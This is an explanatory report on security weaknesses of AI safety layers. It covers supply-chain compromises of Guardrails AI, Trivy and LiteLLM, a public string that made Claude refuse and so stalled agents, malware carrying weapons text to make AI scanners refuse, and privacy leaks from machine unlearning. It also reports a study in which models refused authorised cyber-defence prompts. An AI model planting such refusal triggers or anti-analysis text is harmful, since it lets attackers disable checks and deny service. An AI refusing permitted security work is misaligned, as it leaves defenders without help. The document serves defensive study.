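The MegaSyn researchers proposed waiting lists so that developers could check people's credentials before giving them access to sensitive models, data or code. They also proposed offering models through an API, which lets people send requests to software without having a copy of it. The developer could then limit how many molecules each user generates and steer the results away from toxic molecules. The researchers also suggested a hotline for reporting misuse, a code of conduct for companies and better ethics training for science students, especially in computing. They briefed the White House's science office on their findings.

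An API stops users from changing the sign inside the program. It offers less protection if it also reports the toxicity scores, because users can then pick out the most toxic results as easily as the least toxic. Limits on the number of requests therefore matter even when the developer keeps full control of the code.

Access controls do little about models that anyone can download. Campbell and colleagues consider whether it would help to change the data before people train models on it. The obvious approach is to leave out the most dangerous entries, but they found that models can still extrapolate from the rest. They propose keeping those entries and adding random noise to them. The aim is

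$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2 \mid s=1\big] \gg \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2 \mid s=0\big]$$

where $y$ is a molecule's true value for some property, $\hat f(x)$ is the model's prediction, and $s$ is 1 for sensitive molecules and 0 for all others. In words, the model's average squared error should be much larger for the sensitive molecules.

Noise can go into the measured values or into the descriptions of the molecules. According to the researchers' analysis, noise in the values mainly makes the predictions less consistent, while noise in the descriptions also makes extreme molecules look less extreme. They tested the approach on two sets of artificial data and one set of real molecules. The test on real molecules concerned lipophilicity, or how readily a molecule dissolves in fats, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for toxicity.

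This approach aims to make predictions less useful for seeking harm while keeping them useful for avoiding it. A cautious chemist needs to know that a molecule is too dangerous to pursue, but not which of two very dangerous molecules is worse. Noise that hides only the ranking among the worst molecules would therefore barely affect the chemist's work, but noise that flattens the predictions is riskier because it could make a dangerous molecule look safe. The method can't protect data that is already public or stop a government that can collect its own. Campbell and colleagues designed it with misuse by individuals and small groups in mind.

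*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* extends the concern to models trained on biological data, which can help people develop treatments but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. It argues for early reviews that weigh risks against benefits before problems arise in use.

Four years after the MegaSyn paper, the OPCW's advisers were still recommending measures much like those it had proposed. They wanted the organisation to list the companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, raise awareness among developers and scientific journals, draw up signs of possible misuse and train governments to recognise it. They asked for special attention to tools the public can use without verification, which suggests that voluntary restrictions had not become universal.

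The same advisers also recommended that the organisation explore using AI to look for dangerous chemicals. Predictions about chemicals related to known weapons could help inspectors choose detectors and protective equipment before anyone uses a new agent. For example, little public information exists about four entries that the treaty's members added in 2020 to its list of the most strictly controlled chemicals, and predictions could give an early indication of whether existing protection is adequate. Defenders therefore sometimes need to run the search in the harmful direction, and a ban on every reversed search would also stop this defensive work.

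## Security flaws in guardrail and scanning software

A person has to know what a toxicity score measures to reverse it. Attackers can also exploit bugs in a safety layer's software, regardless of what the layer does.

### Why attackers go after protective software

Protective software has to read unchecked material, as Symantec's scanner did with incoming email, and it tends to have a lot of access. For example, a code scanner often runs in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes a project's software, which may hold the passwords for publishing.

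People also tend to trust security tools by default. An engineer who would hesitate to give an unknown program access to the company's source code may give it to a well-known scanner. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* describes how attackers used such trusted tools in March 2026 as the entry point for a very large supply-chain attack (an attack that reaches its victims through software they already use).

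### Three records for one guardrail library

Guardrails AI, the open-source library that can edit a model's failed answers or request new ones, has at least three entries in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, each with a CVE number and a severity score from 0 to 10.

The first, CVE-2024-45858, arose because users could list the checks they wanted in a configuration file, and the library ran part of that file as Python code. *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, explains that a victim might load a malicious file recommended on a forum. Safety rules are a good disguise for malicious code because the people most likely to load them are trying to make their systems safer. HiddenLayer first contacted the project on 8 July 2024, and the fix came out ten weeks later. The advisory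 gives 0.5.0 as the last affected version, but *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, lists every version before the fix in 0.5.10.

CVE-2026-31233 was a flaw in how the project installed validators, the individual checks that users can download from its online Hub. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026), the installer fetched a description of the validator from the Hub and ran a script named in that description without checking it. Anyone who could publish on the Hub could therefore run code on the computers of people who installed their validator.

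CVE-2026-45758 concerns a malicious release of the library, version 0.10.1, which an attacker published on 11 May 2026 on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. According to the maintainers' explanation, as summarised by the security company Gurucul, the attacker had stolen an employee's access token for GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and used it to start automated workflows that exposed the publishing credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the release to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The malware stole credentials and tried to spread to every package those credentials gave access to.

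| Record | Affected versions | Severity | What an attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-45858 | 0.2.9 to 0.5.9 | 7.8 | A victim who loads a malicious configuration file | Version 0.5.10 |
| CVE-2026-31233 | Up to 0.6.7 | 9.8 | The ability to publish on the Hub, and a victim who installs the validator | None listed as of mid-June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-45758 | 0.10.1 | 9.6 | The project's publishing credentials, and a victim who installs the release | Return to 0.10.0 or upgrade to 0.10.2 |

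The scores are only a rough guide. The 9.8 was calculated as if the attack needed no action by the victim, although somebody has to install the malicious validator. The 9.6 includes that step. GitLab's entry is unclear about whether versions after 0.6.7 have the same flaw, and the library had reached 0.10.0 by May.

Researchers spotted the malicious release within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project, which stopped further downloads. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), at first offered only a return to version 0.10.0. VulDB's *guardrails-ai guardrails 0.10.1 malicious code* later listed 0.10.2 as safe too. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their own systems, but malware of this sort normally sends what it steals to the attacker, so data could still have been stolen from users' machines. The maintainers advised anyone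 who had installed the release to replace every credential on the computer.

### From a scanner to a gateway

Two months earlier, TeamPCP had carried out a longer attack that started with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Trivy looks for vulnerabilities in software, and many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when somebody exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and stole a privileged access token. Kaspersky blames TeamPCP for this theft too, but SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes it to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. Aqua replaced its credentials at the start of March, but not all at once. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, during the few days the replacement took, an attacker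 with an old token that still worked could have used it to steal the new credentials.

On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines, so that those labels pointed to malicious code. A project that requested its usual version could therefore get malware instead. The malware collected passwords and keys while the real scan ran, so users saw normal results.

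Aqua removed the malicious files about three hours later, but the attackers got back in. On 22 March they published more infected copies on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had downloaded the affected copies between 19 and 23 March might have exposed their credentials.

LiteLLM was one of the projects that used Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three causes of what happened next. LiteLLM's pipeline did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. As a result, Trivy could read those credentials, although it only needed to read code.

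On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on a computer with the package installed.

Accounts differ on how the malicious versions of LiteLLM were published. CloudSEK, another security company, says LiteLLM's build system produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded them directly. Direct upload seems more likely. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), noted that 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, also passed on an official advisory that describes a stolen token followed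 by an upload.

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that forwards requests from an organisation's applications to OpenAI, Anthropic or another model provider. It needs a key for each provider, and it handles the text of the requests and answers. Someone who steals the keys can use the models at the owner's expense, and someone who controls the gateway may be able to read confidential prompts.

CloudSEK points out that the same machine may hold credentials for databases, cloud accounts and source code, and the malware searched for all of these. Trend Micro, which also analysed the malware, thought the campaign did not specifically target AI, but that LiteLLM was valuable to the attackers because it held many keys in one place.

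The safety layer in this chain was the Trivy scanner, not LiteLLM. Without a scanner in the pipeline, the attackers would have needed another way to get LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

### How long the malicious packages were live

Published figures for how long the compromised LiteLLM packages were on PyPI before being quarantined range from 40 minutes to five hours. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, just under three hours after the first upload. Kaspersky says about five hours.

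Kaspersky's figure is the easiest to explain because it runs until 16:00. According to Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by then. The quarantine had stopped downloads well before that.

The two shortest figures conflict with PyPI's timeline. PyPI received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 or 46 minutes would have come before that report.

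The download counts also support the longer period. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46-minute window. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counted 102,293 downloads of version 1.82.8 and 16,846 of version 1.82.7 over the whole time they were available. The total, 119,139, matches PyPI's figure of over 119,000, so about 72,000 downloads came after FutureSearch's window closed. If all 119,139 downloads had happened within 46 minutes, the rate would have been about 2,600 a minute, compared with the usual rate of around 1,700 that PyPI gives for all versions of LiteLLM.

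The best estimate is therefore two and a half to three hours. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine, although it differs by about 27 minutes from the time NHS England gives. The number of affected computers is less certain than the number of downloads, since one automated pipeline may download the same package many times.

### Exposed organisations and confirmed breaches

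In August 2026, CloudSEK announced that it had obtained data captured by the attackers and linked it to more than 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar analysed 2,188 organisation records from this data. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stressed that such totals are not victim counts.

A match means that a captured file appears to come from an organisation's systems. SOCRadar rates 56% of the matches as high confidence, but the rating covers only whose file it is, not whether anyone used a stolen password. One large company has over 2,000 pipeline runs in the data but no exposed secrets. CloudSEK recommends saying "potentially exposed" unless somebody has verified that malware ran, data was exfiltrated or an intruder got in. SOCRadar and CloudSEK both sell protection against such attacks, which is another reason to treat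 the totals with some caution.

SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations, or 95%, were already in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. The earliest record dates from 22 minutes after the attackers began changing Trivy's version labels. Most of the exposure seems to have come through security scanners, although many reports named the incident after LiteLLM. Besides Trivy, the data covers KICS, a Checkmarx scanner that the same group compromised on 23 March.

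Far fewer breaches have been publicly confirmed. According to SOCRadar, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter one of the European Commission's cloud accounts and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. FutureSearch confirmed that the LiteLLM malware had run on one of its machines, but reported little damage and no leak of user data.

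More cases may emerge. SOCRadar saw a broker offering data from the campaign for sale, and the FBI warned in July that criminals could use the stolen credentials long after the original attack.

### Whether protective software is a special case

One could object that all software has flaws and that these cases are not evidence of a problem specific to safety tools. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes how TeamPCP also published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package, which programs use to access the company's models and which is not a safety tool. Running text from a configuration file as code is also an old mistake, found in every kind of software.

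The objection is right about where the flaws come from. But an organisation that installs a guardrail adds the guardrail's flaws to those it already had, and people may overlook this because they installed the guardrail to reduce risk. Safety layers also differ from most other software in their position, privileges and the trust people place in them, though the cases provide stronger evidence for some of these differences than for others.

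One argument is that a filter's position makes hostile input unavoidable, because its job is to examine that input. Symantec's scanner is a clear example. The Guardrails AI cases are less clear examples because the attacks came through a configuration file, a downloaded validator and a fake release, and none started with a message to the model.

The damage in LiteLLM's case came from Trivy's access to the publishing credentials. Trivy didn't need that access, and any other tool in the same pipeline could have read the credentials too. A popular scanner is still an unusually good target because it runs in many pipelines and has a legitimate reason to read the code in them.

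The evidence is strongest that the attackers exploited trust in the software. Kaspersky notes that they put their code inside trusted, signed components, where the usual signature checks and dependency scans did not catch it. Trivy's reports also looked normal, so users could not tell from them that the scanner was stealing passwords.

These incidents don't show that projects should stop using scanners. A project that dropped Trivy would avoid another compromise of Trivy, but would probably also release more software with known vulnerabilities. Comparing the two risks would require an estimate of how many attacks the scanner had prevented, and the incident reports don't contain one. Much of the damage came from how projects ran the scanner, which is easier to change.

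### Reducing the added risk

A project can pin its dependencies by specifying an exact version of each one instead of accepting the newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image did this and was unaffected. But PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions.

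The attackers changed the version labels on Trivy's GitHub component, so even projects that had pinned it to a label received malicious code. Aqua recommends pinning to a commit hash instead, a fingerprint of the code that changes whenever the code does.

Pinning also delays security fixes. PyPI suggests a compromise called a cooldown, in which a project waits, for example, three days before installing any new release that isn't a security update. This would have protected users from the two malicious LiteLLM versions and Guardrails AI 0.10.1, which PyPI quarantined within hours.

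However, a cooldown only helps if someone finds the malware before it ends. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malware started so many processes that it crashed a computer. The package had reached the computer through a code editor plugin. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Short-lived credentials make stolen keys less useful. An ordinary PyPI token can still work long after it is stolen, whereas PyPI's Trusted Publishers system gives a project's publishing workflow a temporary token each time it runs. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, and it would at least have made the attack harder. In the Guardrails AI case, however, the attacker was able to start the organisation's own workflows, and someone who can start the publishing workflow may not need to steal a token. PyPI also recommends requiring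 a person to approve each release, which makes it harder to misuse the workflow in this way.

Isolation limits what a compromised scanner can reach. After the attack, LiteLLM began moving its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments. A malicious scanner could still steal source code from its own environment, but the publishing credentials would not be there. Aqua's commercial products appear to have been unaffected, which the company attributes to building them separately from the open-source version of Trivy, with different credentials.

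The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. A code scanner needs to read code but not to publish it, and a guardrail that checks text usually doesn't need the passwords to a company's cloud accounts. Listing a safety layer's access before deployment makes it easier to spot access it doesn't need.

Some safety layers need powerful access to work. A virus scanner can't check files it isn't allowed to open, and a gateway can't forward requests without the providers' keys. The owner of a gateway can give it keys with low spending limits and keep it away from other credentials, but an attacker who takes it over can still use those keys and read the requests that pass through.

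## Refusals that outsiders could trigger or read

The attackers who compromised Trivy needed stolen credentials, but an outsider may be able to misuse a content filter with only some text that it blocks. If an AI system reads that text in a web page or document, the filter can stop the system from doing legitimate work. In early 2026, people noticed that one piece of text from Anthropic's documentation reliably stopped Claude, the company's language model, this way.

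### A test string for developers

Many applications stream Claude's answers, displaying the text as the model generates it. Since the Claude 4 models, classifiers have checked these streams and cut off answers that may violate Anthropic's policies. The application then gets only the text generated so far and a "stop reason" of "refusal", and it has to supply its own explanation for the user. Anthropic distinguished these refusals from the ones Claude writes as ordinary answers and from the API's rejection of invalid requests with an error code.

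Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic documented a string that always triggered a refusal, so developers could test whether their applications handled refusals without writing a prompt that really broke the rules. But the string worked anywhere in the model's input, including text that came from strangers.

Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original post about the problem. In January 2026, Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what it was seemed to be enough to trigger the refusal. She expected people to put the string in malicious programs to prevent analysis, or to use it against scrapers that send web pages to Claude.

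By 13 May, a later version of Anthropic's documentation, *Streaming refusals*, no longer included the string. Frichette says Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of that month. A Hacker News user found that the string had no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

### How one document could keep blocking requests

A chat application usually sends the model the whole conversation with every new request. Suppose a user asked an assistant to summarise a web page that contained the string:

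1. The application fetched the page and added its text to the conversation.
2. It sent the conversation to Claude, and the string triggered a refusal.
3. The application saved the conversation, including the page.
4. The user asked an unrelated question. The application sent the saved conversation along with it, so the string triggered another refusal.

Retrying didn't help, because each attempt included the same text. The refusals continued until someone removed the page from the conversation or cleared the whole history. Anthropic told developers in its documentation to do this after every refusal, but not all applications did.

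Stored history also makes accidental false positives more disruptive. Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmless documents triggers a refusal, and an agent keeps everything it reads. After 50 documents, the chance that at least one has blocked all further work is $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 5%. An agent that starts a new conversation for each document would fail only on the 1 in 1,000 that trigger a refusal.

*The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post by an AI agent called Tom that runs on Claude, describes an attack using a string that makes Claude refuse. Someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, where editors leave messages, and commented "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". After that, every scheduled session that fetched the page stopped. According to the post, finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging.

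The sessions ended without an error message, as they might have after a timeout or a bug. The logs did show usage policy violations, but these made it look as if the agent itself was misbehaving. Removing its Wikipedia task didn't solve the problem, probably because the string was still in the context saved from earlier runs. The eventual fix was to replace the string before it reached the model and clear the old context.

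Ordinary monitoring could easily miss such a failure. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explains that a stop reason is part of a successful response. The company's current documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, warns that monitoring only error rates won't detect refusals, and that a refused request in a batch counts as "succeeded". According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, developers using the company's toolkit for building agents once had to search individual stream events to find a refusal. Asking Claude to help debug could also have failed if the logs contained the string.

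### Website owners and malware authors

The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of a personal website in response to a flood of spam from language models. In a test, Claude's chat application paused the conversation when asked about a page that contained the string. The method was somewhat unreliable because Claude often read a saved copy of a page instead of the current one, and the string worked only with certain formatting.

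The string gave website owners a way to block Claude, but it blocked readers who wanted help understanding a page as well as spammers. It also had no effect on other companies' models. One Hacker News user had put the string in a code repository without knowing whether it was useful. Others in the thread disagreed about whether the blocking was fair. One thought people who ignored a project's ban on AI deserved to be blocked, while another asked about people who use AI only to understand the code.

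There is little evidence that malware carried the string. Frichette lists one case "seen in the wild" but gives no details beyond a reference to "vibe reversing" malware.

There is better evidence of malware that carried other text designed to trigger refusals. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) examines a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons, followed by the malicious code. The text was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to answer, rather than to persuade it that the file was safe. A refusal would let the malware through if the surrounding software treated "no answer" as "nothing found".

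Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read all of it and identified both the planted text and the malicious code. Gemini did the same in its chatbot, but a guardrail blocked its response through the API. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup. Cohen sometimes saw a blocked model start to describe the malware before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal, so the model could do at least part of the analysis.

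These tests covered one file with the settings of the time, and they don't show that any organisation missed malware because of the trick. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the security company Socket found similar text about biological and nuclear weapons in another version of the worm. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reproduces a technical analysis that stresses that conventional detection still works. The trick mainly threatens systems that rely on a language model for the first check. The package in Cohen's sample was supposed to contain only type definitions but ran code during installation, which was one warning sign that could be detected without AI.

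### A safer way to test refusals

Tom's post compares the refusal string to the EICAR test file, which contains harmless text that antivirus programs flag by design. People use it to check that a scanner works without handling real malware. A Hacker News user compared the string to a standard text for testing spam filters.

All three let people test a safety layer without real harmful content, and outsiders can send any of them, but they differ in how much gets blocked. A spam filter that recognises its test text normally sets aside one email, but Claude stopped the whole task in which it read the string, and sometimes later tasks too.

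A safer way to test refusals would keep the trigger out of the text the model reads. Developers could request a simulated refusal through a separate setting that web pages and documents can't change. A commenter on Aphyr's blog suggested something similar. Anthropic could also restrict the setting to test accounts, apply it to one request at a time and label the result as a test. That label would have kept people from mistaking the failures on Wikipedia for misconduct by the agent.

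Giving each developer a private test string would be a weaker solution. Outsiders couldn't look it up in the documentation, but anyone who found it in a leaked log could use it.

### Any false positive can deny service

Removing the test string did not remove the general problem. Let $u$ be a legitimate request and $w$ some text that an outsider can add to what the system reads. Write $C(u,w)=1$ if the safety layer blocks the combination and 0 if it doesn't. An outsider can deny service whenever they can supply a $w$ for which

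$$C(u,\varnothing)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad C(u,w)=1$$

where $\varnothing$ means no added text. In other words, every false positive that an outsider can cause is a way to deny service. This applies even if $w$ really does look harmful. The text about weapons in the malware was the kind of thing a filter should notice, but the request to scan the file was still legitimate.

Zhang and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that attackers could use false positives in language models' safeguards to deny service. The test string made this easier because it was public and predictable. Olejnik notes in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that ordinary sensitive words can also cause refusals, though their effect depends on the policy and the context.

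The damage depends on what the surrounding software does after a refusal. Olejnik describes an automated audit in which the model's answers determine which checks to run. If the model refuses at the start, none of the checks run, and the record can look like a completed audit. Frichette gives the example of a user on a shared system who triggers refusals so that a compliance bot can't check that user's sessions.

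Counting a refusal as a pass lets attackers avoid the check by triggering one. By default, OpenAI's guardrails library similarly recorded no violation when a check failed to run. But if a refusal counts as a failure, an outsider who can add text to someone else's document can get it rejected. Olejnik recommends a third result, "assessment incomplete", followed by another method of checking. Cohen suggests sending refused files to conventional analysis, an isolated test environment or a person. A second check is safer than either default, but it costs money, and an outsider who causes many refusals can create a backlog.

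Software can also remove known triggers before the model reads them. Tom's post describes a filter that does this for NanoClaw, the software the agent runs on. According to an AI-generated explanation of source code on Traces, another agent framework, Clawdbot, removes the test string to protect its saved conversations. Such filters work well against one fixed string, but they can't list every text a classifier might misjudge. Anthropic now recommends retrying refused requests on another Claude model, which helps only if that model's safeguards accept the same text.

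Rules that aren't about safety can cause the same problem. Several Hacker News users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disconnected or required extra payment after reading a project history that mentioned OpenClaw, another agent program, in a particular format. Others could not reproduce this. Commenters guessed that Anthropic was trying to detect a type of use its subscriptions didn't cover. Some immediately suggested adding the same text to projects to keep Claude users away.

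### Legitimate security work that models refuse

Many false positives happen without an attacker. Security staff have to discuss malware and exploits to defend against them, so their requests can resemble an attacker's. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a request that Claude Code blocked in April, which was to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The error message gave users a form to apply for an adjustment through a Cyber Verification Program.

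In March 2026, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI published *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a larger study of such refusals. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the prompts therefore came from people with permission to do the work. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

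Software that searched for phrases typical of refusals classified 12.2% of the answers as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. Across tasks, it ranged from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for making systems more secure, with malware analysis at 34.3%.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of eleven security-sensitive words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of prompts that contained none, a ratio of 2.72. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those that did not.

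Going by these percentages, only about 5% of the prompts contained any of the eleven words. Roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of prompts without them, so the words can't explain most of the refusals. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict refusals. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only the sensitive words and mentions of authorisation did so 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. Refusals seem to have depended more on a prompt's general similarity to harmful requests than on particular words.

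Campbell, Kale and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as "semantically equivalent", but their main comparison was between different prompts that students happened to write, and those with sensitive words may also have asked for riskier things. Their evidence about authorisation is somewhat stronger, because they rewrote prompts to remove mentions of it and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the rewriting could have changed other details, and they don't report resending the original prompts as a control. Some refusals might have disappeared anyway, since models don't always give the same answer. The study's highest refusal rate, 50% for prompts with both a sensitive word and a mention of authorisation, appears to come from only about ten prompts.

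The software also overcounted refusals. In a check of 200 answers, it classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35%. It counted any answer containing a phrase such as "potentially malicious" as a refusal, even if the model went on to help. These phrases are probably more common in answers about exploits than in answers about logs, so this error could have inflated the 2.72 ratio as well as the overall rates.

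The models date from 2024, and the study covered single requests, not longer conversations. The researchers planned to compare teams' refusal rates with their competition scores but report no result, so it's unclear how much the refusals hurt the students' defence. A person can often rephrase a refused request, so the researchers worry more about autonomous security agents, which may fail without anyone noticing.

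Models may treat a claim of authorisation as a sign that the request is sensitive, or as a trick, because attackers often make the same claim. A model can't verify the claim from the text alone. Checking users' credentials outside the conversation, as Anthropic's program appears to do, is more reliable than teaching the model to believe such claims.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal also carries information. Frichette points out that the test string could reveal that an application used Claude, because other companies' models would not be expected to react to it. Anthropic's refusals now include a policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. These details help developers find the cause of a problem, but if an application passes them on, outsiders also learn more about where the limits are.

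Refusals can also reveal information about private data. Suppose an assistant reads confidential files and then answers customers' questions. If it refuses a harmless question only when a certain file contains sensitive material, a customer can infer from the refusal that the file contains such material. The system then lacks noninterference, the property that what an observer sees does not depend on secret inputs.

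Defenders can also use this information. Cohen recommends treating text designed to manipulate a scanner as evidence against the file that contains it. In October 2026, *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from the security software vendor CrowdStrike, proposed a broader version of the idea called Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. If a piece of code triggers a model's guardrails, defenders could treat that as a reason to investigate the code. The proposal's value depends on how much more often models refuse requests about vulnerable code than about sound code.

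For example, suppose 1% of a company's files have a serious flaw, and a model refuses requests about 40% of the flawed files and 10% of the sound ones. The chance that a refused file has a flaw is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.4}{0.01\times0.4+0.99\times0.1}\approx 3.9\%$$

A refusal would then mean a flaw was almost four times as likely, which could help staff decide what to check first. But about 96% of the refused files would be sound, and most of the flawed ones would still be among the files the model accepted. In the competition study, models often refused legitimate requests that merely resembled harmful ones, which is some reason to expect many false alarms. Attackers who have the code can also see refusals, so defenders of open-source software would gain an advantage only by acting on them first.

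## Deleting data from a model can reveal the data

A refusal can hint at what a private file contains. Comparing a model before and after unlearning can reveal much more about the deleted data, even when the deletion works perfectly.

### Why developers delete data from trained models

Privacy law is one reason to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a "right to be forgotten". *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) notes that a company typically has about a month to erase a person's data after a request. Removing the record from a database isn't enough if a model trained on it can still reveal it. Safety is another reason. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) lists both harmful information and private data among the things a language model may have absorbed.

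The surest method, called exact unlearning, is to retrain the model from scratch without the data. This can be very expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. A cheaper exact method, SISA, splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so deleting data usually requires retraining only one model.

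Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. Gradient ascent, for example, runs training in reverse on the unwanted data, so the model gets worse at predicting it. These methods usually don't guarantee that the data's influence is gone. A language model may pass standard tests of forgetting and still produce the information when somebody rephrases the question. Better methods could fix that problem, but even retraining from scratch does not stop people from comparing the old and new versions of the model.

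### How two averages reveal a salary

Suppose a company publishes the average salary of a four-person team, which is 50 (in thousands). One person asks the company to remove their salary, and it publishes the average of the other three, which is 40. The new figure is exactly what it would have been if the company had never counted the fourth person. But anyone who saw both figures can calculate

$$4\times 50-3\times 40=80$$

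and that is the deleted salary. Neither average reveals it alone. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, use a similar example, with a model that reveals the sum of its training records.

The leak is smaller if two people leave at once. If the remaining two average 35, an observer learns that the deleted salaries add up to 130, but not how they divide. Rounding also helps in large groups. With 1,000 people and averages rounded to the nearest whole number, an observer's estimate of a single deleted salary could be off by almost 1,000, too much to be useful.

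Linear regression is a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) deleted a record from such a model by fully retraining it without that record. They showed that someone with the weights from before and after the deletion, plus other data from the same population, could recover the record almost perfectly. When they tested a regression model on income data without any deletion, an observer could barely do better than guessing whether a given person was in the training set. Publishing the retrained model therefore exposed a record that had been fairly safe when only the original model was public.

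### What an observer can learn from a classifier's answers

Outsiders often can't see a model's weights. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied an observer who can only send inputs to a classifier and read the probability it gives each possible answer. The observer has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it and then deleted it. Even that can be sensitive, because if a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

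The researchers used seven datasets, including census-style records, traffic accidents and small images. In the main tests, they deleted one record and retrained the model from scratch. They compared an observer who had queried both versions with one who had queried only the original. Querying only the original is a good baseline for a person deciding whether to ask for deletion, because the original model would stay in use if they didn't ask.

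Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the observer ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data. Guessing gives 0.5. For a logistic regression model on the Insta-NY dataset, the AUC was 0.490 with only the original model and 0.983 with both versions. For a decision tree on the Adult income data, it rose from 0.497 to 0.882. But for a simple neural network on the same income data, it rose only from 0.503 to 0.506, so deletion doesn't always expose the deleted person. Chen and colleagues suggest that decision trees are especially vulnerable because removing one record can change the tree's structure.

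Two further measures show how much privacy people lose. The degradation count is the share of records for which an observer with both versions is more confident of the right answer than an observer with only one, and the degradation rate is the average gain in confidence. For one decision tree, the count was 85% and the rate was 28 percentage points.

### Defining the leak as a game

A failed attack doesn't show that a cleverer one would fail too. Gao and colleagues therefore define the leak in terms of games, as cryptographers do, so that a proof can cover every observer with realistic computing power. The game for deletion inference goes as follows:

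1. A challenger draws a dataset, picks two records from it at random, $e_0$ and $e_1$, and shows both to the observer.
2. The challenger trains a model, and the observer queries it.
3. The challenger flips a coin to choose $b$, which is 0 or 1, then deletes $e_b$ and updates the model.
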